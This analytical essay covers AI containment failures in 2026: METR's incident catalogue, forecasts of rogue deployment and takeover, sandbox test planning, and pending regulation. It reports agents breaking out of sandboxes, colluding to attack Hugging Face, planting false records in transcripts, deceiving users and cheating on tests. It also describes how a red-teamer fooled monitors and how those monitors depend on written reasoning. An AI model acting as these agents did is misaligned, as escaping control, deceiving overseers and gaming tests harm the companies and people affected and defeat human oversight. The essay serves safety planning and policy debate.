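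Even three million well-chosen runs would be weak evidence about a stronger model, because the rule assumes that p stays the same. If the next model is 100 times more likely to find and use an opening, one in a million becomes one in 10,000, and another three million runs would produce about 300 lapses. The clean record can't rule that out, because the old model may have missed several ways out that were only slightly too hard for it. Mozilla's results with Firefox suggest that a change of that size is plausible.

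Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of predicting rare failures from small tests. A model can behave well in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test request will produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does during the test, and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. If the worst request in a sample of a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the harmful behaviour, a sample of a million will probably contain worse ones, and the pattern among the highest probabilities in the small sample suggests how much worse.

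This could help a company forecast how an existing model will behave when many more people use it. It is harder to apply to an agent, whose run may include thousands of actions, than to a model that gives a single answer. It also extrapolates from few requests to many, whereas forecasting containment mostly requires extrapolating from one model to the next.

### Lapses missing from the count

Anthropic found its four incidents by searching old transcripts, and the two victims it contacted in July had not noticed the incidents. Without those searches, the public would know of only four of the year's eight main incidents. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but it had AI models sorting its alerts, which many smaller organisations do not have.

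A simple correction shows how much this could matter. Let c be the share of all tests that somebody has searched, and s the share of lapses that a search finds. Then

true number ≈ known number ÷ (c × s).

If companies have searched half of all tests and found three quarters of the lapses in them, the eight known incidents imply a total of about 21. Both inputs are guesses. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents it now knows about, but the real share could be lower because others may remain undiscovered. For comparison, a Belgian survey suggested that only 3 or 4 per cent of laboratory infections had become public.

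Nobody knows c either. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have overlooked. The count omits lapses at developers that never search for them.

Most of the searching also depends on AI models, because no team of people could read millions of transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that helped analyse the Hugging Face attack repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident in their conclusions.

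The most important gap in the record is probably the week after the attack. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The outside investigators' remit ended on 13 July, and OpenAI has published little about what the agents did with that access. The newsletter Platformer relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the public evidence is consistent with agents having hidden copies of themselves inside the company, or even having copied out their own weights. It is, but the evidence is so thin that it is consistent with almost anything, so it does not show that Patel's scenario is likely or that the week passed without a lapse.

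### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the largest public collection of cases, lists 44 in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and deception is what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent.

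Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if someone had used it. This supports the optimistic view, at least for the models of early 2026.

The catalogue can't give a rate of incidents, because METR chose the cases for their interest and has no total number of runs to divide by. Eighteen are the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its own capability tests. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them Anthropic's and three OpenAI's. Anthropic probably has more cases because it described more of its models' misbehaviour in public, not because its models misbehave more often. Companies taking part in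 METR's risk assessment supplied the last two anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

The severity scores also come from a Claude Opus 4.7 grader, and seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7. This may not have biased the scores, but it would be better to have another developer's model check them.

The catalogue is more useful for showing how the worst known behaviour changes over time. METR assembled most of it for a report covering February and March. By July, OpenAI's agents were planting false records in their own transcripts, and even these crude attempts were a more serious attack on the record than anything in METR's collection. One such change in a few months is not enough to estimate how fast the worst behaviour is escalating, but a forecast based on the worst case known in March would have been too low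 by July.

### Forecasts of rogue deployment

People who forecast "loss of control" are often forecasting different events. The writer Samuel Hammond, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves, as OpenAI's agents did, from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. METR uses an intermediate category, the *rogue deployment*, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and which could still be on the developer's own computers.

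METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the May report concluded that agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

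Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can when a model writes out its reasoning. METR's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on models continuing to reason in writing, and the newest models do more without written reasoning.

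The July attack fits METR's forecast. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days without permission, but inside runs that OpenAI had started and could stop. It is hard to give METR much credit for it, though, because "substantially more plausible" has no number attached, so almost no outcome could have proved the forecast wrong.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, made a more definite prediction. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that agents at the leading companies will likely be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. Cotra thinks this could lead to a takeover if the agents then recruited newer models and weakened the systems meant to detect them. The six-month forecast covers only the agents' ability to set up the deployment, not whether they will do so or whether a takeover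 would follow.

Cotra also writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a judgement about distance, not a probability, and it assumes that progress toward takeover can be measured. The second half could be much harder than the first, since the July agents were not trying to hide from a human investigation or gain lasting power.

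Cotra's surprise may be more informative than the forecast. Before the investigation, Cotra assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, and did not expect them to have worked together or given up their own chances of success for the group. Several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their runs early. A specialist who had read the public statements was wrong about the scale, the motives and the methods. Forecasters who have only public statements about other incidents may be making similar mistakes.

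Other forecasts are too vague to test. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that loss of control "could" cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Because the claim is only that it could happen, ten years without a catastrophe would not prove it false.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people and machines predict events. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that reports the median probability given by four leading AI models. The table compares the dashboard's September forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with a human expert panel's answers to a similar question in May and June.

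| By the end of | AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The AI models' forecasts put the chance at only 0.01 per cent for the first 12 months, then add 0.46 percentage points over the next 3.3 years, or about 0.14 points a year. This implies that the yearly risk becomes roughly 14 times as high, although the 0.01 per cent figure is so small that rounding alone could change this ratio a good deal. Under an assumption of faster AI progress over the next six months, the models' median forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67 per cent.

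The figures in the table are forecasts of catastrophe, not of escape. A person could use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe, and an agent could escape and do only minor damage. A low figure is therefore compatible with many escapes, and it mostly reflects how hard it is to kill 800 million people.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Nobody can yet score these predictions, but the same kinds of people have also predicted AI's abilities, and those forecasts can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

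Some forecasts greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. On METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete with 80 per cent reliability, most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and agents reached that level in April.

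This is a reason to take Cotra's six-month forecast seriously, since it is about ability. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. If Cotra's forecast is off in the same way, agents would gain the ability between February 2027 and February 2028.

It also weakens one argument for trusting the dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute's point that an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark by July. Superforecasters were among the worst at predicting AI, so matching them is less impressive on this subject than on elections or wars.

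Forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but Todd notes that most of them correctly expected it to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Their record therefore doesn't justify multiplying every risk estimate by the same factor. An escape depends both on what AI can do and on how slowly the rest of the world changes, because it requires a capable agent and an operator who has not adapted. Todd's results suggest that the ability will arrive earlier than most people expect, but they don't show whether companies will have secured their sandboxes by then.

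### What each view should predict by the end of 2028

The five views will be easier to judge if their supporters commit to predictions in advance. The predictions below are meant to make each view specific enough to be proved wrong within two years. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, and a supporter could reasonably choose others.

| View | What it should predict | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
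| The failures are operational and can be fixed | Lapses per test fall at least tenfold where companies check their networks and watch their runs | Lapses continue at the old rate in environments that outsiders have checked |
| Organisations will keep making such errors | At least one serious lapse a year through a kind of opening that the same company had promised to close | Two years of rapid development and thorough searching without such a lapse |
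| The lapses are a floor | New models keep finding routes that were on nobody's checklist, and more lapses involve unknown flaws | Several generations attack the same sandbox and find nothing that earlier models missed |
| Containment works for a while | Well-run sandboxes hold at first, but monitors take longer to catch each new generation | Well-run sandboxes fail against the very next generation, or detection times stay flat through several |
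| What matters most is whether the system tries to get out | Given the same opening, equally capable models with different training differ at least tenfold in how often they use it | Use of openings rises with capability, whatever the training |

It will take a lot of data to establish the tenfold fall. Suppose that Anthropic repeats its July review on another 141,006 comparable runs and finds nothing. If the rate had not changed at all, the chance that three incidents would all land in the first of two equal batches is

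(1/2)^3 = 12.5 per cent.

That is suggestive but not convincing. The clean second batch would need about 242,000 runs to bring the figure down to 5 per cent. If Anthropic searched those runs as thoroughly as the old ones, the result would support the claim that the rate had fallen, but not that it had fallen tenfold.

The prediction about unknown flaws has the same problem. One of the year's eight main incidents required such flaws. With so few cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 53 per cent, so a rise to one in four would be weak evidence for the prediction. A company could test it better by keeping an unchanged copy of a sandbox and letting each new model attack it, because the results would not depend on how many accidents became public.

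AISI's results come close to the threshold for the view that puts alignment first. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models differ in ability as well as in training. A developer could make a fairer comparison by training two copies of one model differently and giving both the same opportunity to take such actions, ideally in a setting that neither could recognise as a test.

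Severity matters as well as frequency. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a five-level scale for loss of control, and IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. IST's *Q&A* explains that people could in theory still reverse a Level 3 event, but not a Level 4 event. A Level 3 event before the end of 2028 should surprise someone who thinks the failures are operational, at least if it happens in a well-run environment, but not someone who thinks organisations will keep making errors.

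People may disagree about what caused such an event. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, warns that harm from misaligned AI can easily look like human misuse, corporate negligence or ordinary technical disruption. After the Hugging Face attack, some observers blamed OpenAI's procedures and others blamed its models, and both had evidence. Supporters of rival views could agree beforehand on who will classify each incident and what access that person needs. Otherwise, each side will count the same lapse as evidence for its own prediction.

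Two years without new containment failures would count against the view that today's failures are the least we should expect from more capable systems, but only if models had become much more capable in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster from a system strong enough to win, whenever it is built, so their prediction would not be tested if progress stalled. If AI systems could do nearly all the work of the best human researchers by 2028 and still found no new ways out of a sandbox that outsiders had tested, their supporters would have to explain why.

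## How plans for stronger systems should change

A company that wants to test a stronger model next month has to choose its safeguards before it knows which of the five views is right. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all announced new safeguards in August 2026, and most of them repair a particular link that had failed.

### What developers and AISI have changed

| What failed | Remedy | State in August 2026 |
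|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server gave agents a route to the internet | OpenAI removed the server from its research sandboxes and put risky workloads behind two network barriers, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster | Server gone; OpenAI still narrowing the list of permitted destinations |
| Agents took over the machine beneath their sandbox | Virtual-machine sandboxes, which give untrusted code a simulated computer of its own | Required since 20 July |
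| On-call staff let the June run continue | Round-the-clock paging for severe alerts, and a pause unless staff can clear the alert within 30 minutes | In use; automatic shutdown still in development |
| What people saw in May did not reach the leaders who responded in July | Rules on who must hear of misbehaviour and who may approve a restart | Still in development |
| Irregular's machines were online when Anthropic thought they were not | Anthropic asks outside testers to seal the sandbox by default and verify it before every evaluation | In force for outside cyber tests |
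| Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the tests | A classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person | In use inside Anthropic |
| AISI gave agents open internet access as standard | AISI staff must "actively" justify internet access | Rule adopted; finer network controls under construction |
| Nobody at AISI was watching the test itself | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run | On its way |

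OpenAI lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but many of the items describe work it had only begun. It dealt with the server and the virtual machines first. It had not finished the rules about warnings, although they address a failure that no firewall could have prevented.

The pause rule may also be too slow once an attack is under way. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear a severe alert. On 11 July, according to OpenAI's log, agents first made a Hugging Face server disclose its settings at 04:38 and posted working credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. The rule is more useful against the slower probing that comes before a break-in. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test if nobody answers the page, but its summary describes fully automatic shutdown only as an "end goal".

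Anthropic's classifier avoids this delay because it acts before the command runs, though it can only stop what it recognises.

OpenAI's two barriers protect much better than one only if no single weakness can defeat both. The company describes them as independent and says it is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so for now these claims are supported only by the company's own account.

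AISI's rule corrects an odd exception. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it told to carry out attacks had the loosest network restrictions.

### Planning 10,000 runs

Suppose a company has trained a model much better at hacking than any that caused trouble in 2026. The company wants to run a hacking exercise 10,000 times to find out how dangerous the model is.

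Planners should first decide whether to test a stronger model's abilities at all, which depends on what the result could change. If the company would lock the model away whatever the score, the test adds risk for little benefit. If staff are going to use the model anyway, skipping the test only means they will learn about its abilities later, with more at stake.

A yes to the test need not be a yes to 10,000 runs at once. If one run in 1,000 would lead to a lapse, the company should expect ten lapses from the full set. Suppose instead that it runs batches of 500, reviews each one before starting the next, and stops after the first batch that contains a lapse. It should then expect about

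(500 × 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.999^500) ≈ 1.3

lapses in total. This works only if the reviews find the lapses, and one of Anthropic's went unnoticed for seven months.

The next decision is what the sandbox can reach. Anthropic's default for outside testers is a single connection, to the model itself, with the access keys kept outside the sandbox. The company can copy software packages in beforehand instead of using a live mirror. If the exercise seems to need the internet, someone should have to explain why a stored copy of the relevant pages won't do. Anthropic will consider internet access for an unreleased model if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop runs that leave their scope. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that in advance for a model much stronger than its predecessors.

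OpenAI's new design still lets risky workloads use a cached internet service for some tasks. In May, agents got online through the web cache. OpenAI now appears to withhold live fetching from these workloads, which should make the cache safer, but it is still a shared service that needs defending.

Then the company needs evidence that the barrier holds. Anthropic asks testers to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tell it to try to escape. If it succeeds, it should stop and report. People supervise closely, the machine has no internet access, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one. These precautions partly address the worry about asking an untested system to attack its own barriers.

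How many attempts are enough? By the rule of three, 1,000 failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of 0.3 per cent. If one in 100 of the planned runs would involve an equally serious search, the test contains 100 searches, and the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.003)^100 ≈ 26 per cent.

Bringing that limit down to 3 per cent takes about 10,000 failed attempts, as many as there are runs in the test. Even then, the model may not have tried its hardest, or may have succeeded without reporting it. The company can check for unreported successes by recording all traffic between the inner and outer sandboxes. To check the model's effort, it can plant a flaw it knows the model can find. If the model misses that flaw, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

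Every task must also be solvable. A company testing a stronger model wants tasks that older models failed, so it can't weed out impossible tasks by dropping those. A person or a script should solve each task in the actual sandbox, which also shows that the target is switched on. When Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them as broken, misconfigured or open to cheating. The same share here would affect over 1,000 runs. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

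Tasks that a model can cheat on do more lasting damage in training than in a test. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic therefore has to examine how its new model was trained as well as what the test contains.

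Before the first batch, it must also decide who may stop the run. Anyone on call should be able to stop it without first proving that something is wrong. Restarting should need approval from someone who doesn't depend on the results. OpenAI's responders were slow to begin stopping the tests in July, and the company is now building a tool that can halt every run of a given type at once. Staff could rehearse by timing how long it takes to stop a harmless batch.

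Finally, the company should write down which findings will halt the test, because people under pressure are good at explaining a finding away. Reasonable triggers include:

- contact with any outside address that is not on a short list;
- messages between agents that are meant to work alone;
- use of a password the company did not issue for the task;
- a gap in the monitor's records.

The first trigger alone would have helped OpenAI a great deal. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. According to OpenAI's log, that was 32 hours before agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application and more than three days before Hugging Face's servers disclosed anything. The package server was allowed to contact software registries, so an alarm on all outside traffic would have been useless, but an alarm on traffic to anything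 outside a list of registries would have covered the bug tracker.

### What each view would add or refuse

| View | Would add | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are operational and can be fixed | A published count of runs and lapses, so that others can see whether the checks work | Further delay once every check has passed |
| Organisations will keep making such errors | An automatic block that the test team can't switch off, and an outside inspector who approves restarts | The company's own word that it did the checks |
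| The lapses are a floor | A strict limit on how capable a model anyone may train | The test itself, and the model, if it might be strong enough to win |
| Containment works for a while | An approval that expires with each new model, and a measure of how long monitors take to notice an escape | A model far stronger than the last one the sandbox withstood |
| What matters most is whether the system tries to get out | Earlier trials that leave harmless openings and record whether the model uses them | A hacking test for a model that keeps using them |

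A company that adopted the last refusal would have to stop testing Mythos 5 and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, because all three were sometimes willing to take a severely harmful action in one of Anthropic's simulations of this year's incidents. Mythos 5 was willing about 80 per cent of the time, and the two newer models about 30 per cent. The company could instead refuse to test only models that exceed a set rate, but nobody has shown what rate in a simulation corresponds to an acceptable risk on a real network.

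People who see today's lapses as the least to expect from stronger systems have a different problem, because their main advice comes too late once a company has a model to test. They would probably tell the company to keep the model switched off, which is coherent but hard to follow if staff already rely on the model for their work.

The basic plan makes sense on all five views, even without these additions. It consists of sealed networks, checks before each batch, solvable tasks, live monitoring, a clear right to stop and written triggers. Someone who expects a superintelligence to defeat every sandbox can still want fewer break-ins until then. That person might worry that a clean record will encourage companies to build the next model, but past break-ins have not obviously discouraged them.

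### Measures that depend on a crux

A company could promise not to train or run a model beyond a certain capability until its sandbox has withstood the strongest existing model. How much this protects depends on how smoothly risk rises with capability. Tests on one model are a good guide to how well the sandbox will contain the next if the next is only slightly better at escaping, but the limit gives false comfort if the new model finds a whole class of escape routes that its predecessor could not find. OpenAI's decision to put its largest training run on hold resembles such a promise, since the company wants to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before it proceeds.

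Slowing development across the industry would leave more time to work on every safeguard. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools to pace the whole field don't yet exist. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as help with slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary.

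The careful wording made it easy for people who disagree about whether to slow down now to sign, but it committed them to nothing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) raises an objection in its title, that each company may want everyone to slow down but lose by going first. It also quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

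Support has grown firmer since July. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Lawfulness matters because rivals who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate and called this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive went further than the July statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up, though progress would still seem fast.

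In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei's follow-up proposes required risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That assumption is close to the view that today's containment failures are operational. Yet Amodei also wants a slowdown, which shows that a person can think the errors are fixable and still doubt that companies will fix them while moving at full speed.

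Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to attempt some form of pacing but writes that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, and he fears that hurried policymakers will choose a flawed mechanism.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computers, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then face a cap on the share of computing used to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year, but they say this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

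If containment improved at the rates at which aviation and nuclear power became safer, an extra year would reduce errors per test by only 7 to 16 per cent. Companies might learn faster than that, but only if they spent the year on containment, which a cap on computing power would not make them do.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind and copying, but less so once they rely on their own research. Lifland and colleagues spent less than a week on their proposals and call them tentative.

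The most demanding option is not to build such systems at all. An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, which had more than 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. The case for this depends on the view that stronger systems' containment failures will be at least as bad as today's. Amodei rejects the option because it would deprive people of the benefits, including cures for diseases, or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. An enforced international ban would address the second objection but not the first. Someone who thinks human extinction is the most likely result won't give much weight to either.

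### Who checks from outside

The plan for 10,000 runs still leaves the company to judge its own work. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log all serious agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in more depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's remedies address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and a narrower inquiry would establish the basic facts first.

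No developer has yet published an outside investigation on that scale, though METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic comes much closer than the six days at OpenAI. Even long access may not produce an answer. Anthropic searched its own training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. That is a reason to let outsiders look as well, and to allow some restarts before there is a complete explanation.

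METR's proposal is voluntary. The most direct attempt in the United States to compel developers is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

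Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concludes that an event identical to OpenAI's would not appear to trigger the emergency powers. One could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and an agent inside Hugging Face's servers has left any such environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

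The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it was probably not written with this case in mind. Some exemption is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and reports of every simulated sabotage would bury the serious ones. A better rule would exempt whatever stays inside the test and require a report as soon as anything gets outside it. The sponsors may get a chance to rewrite the draft, because bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

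A separate bipartisan bill relies more on inspection. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers would have to report accidents to a federal centre and let licensed outside verifiers audit them for critical safety incidents. Each violation could bring a $1 million fine. Some in the industry object to the auditing and data-sharing rules. The fine is small for companies of this size, but regular audits could have found Anthropic's open network path without a scandal at another company to prompt the search.

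The European Commission already has a law it can use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent formal requests after it decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

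The Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open in December, though the decision may be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

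*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these tests. Some argue that its research exemption excludes them. If they are right, European law, much like the Kill Switch Act, would apply to a model once customers had it but not during the tests in which developers remove its safeguards. A company planning 10,000 runs of a stronger model would then answer to a regulator only after the most dangerous stage was over.
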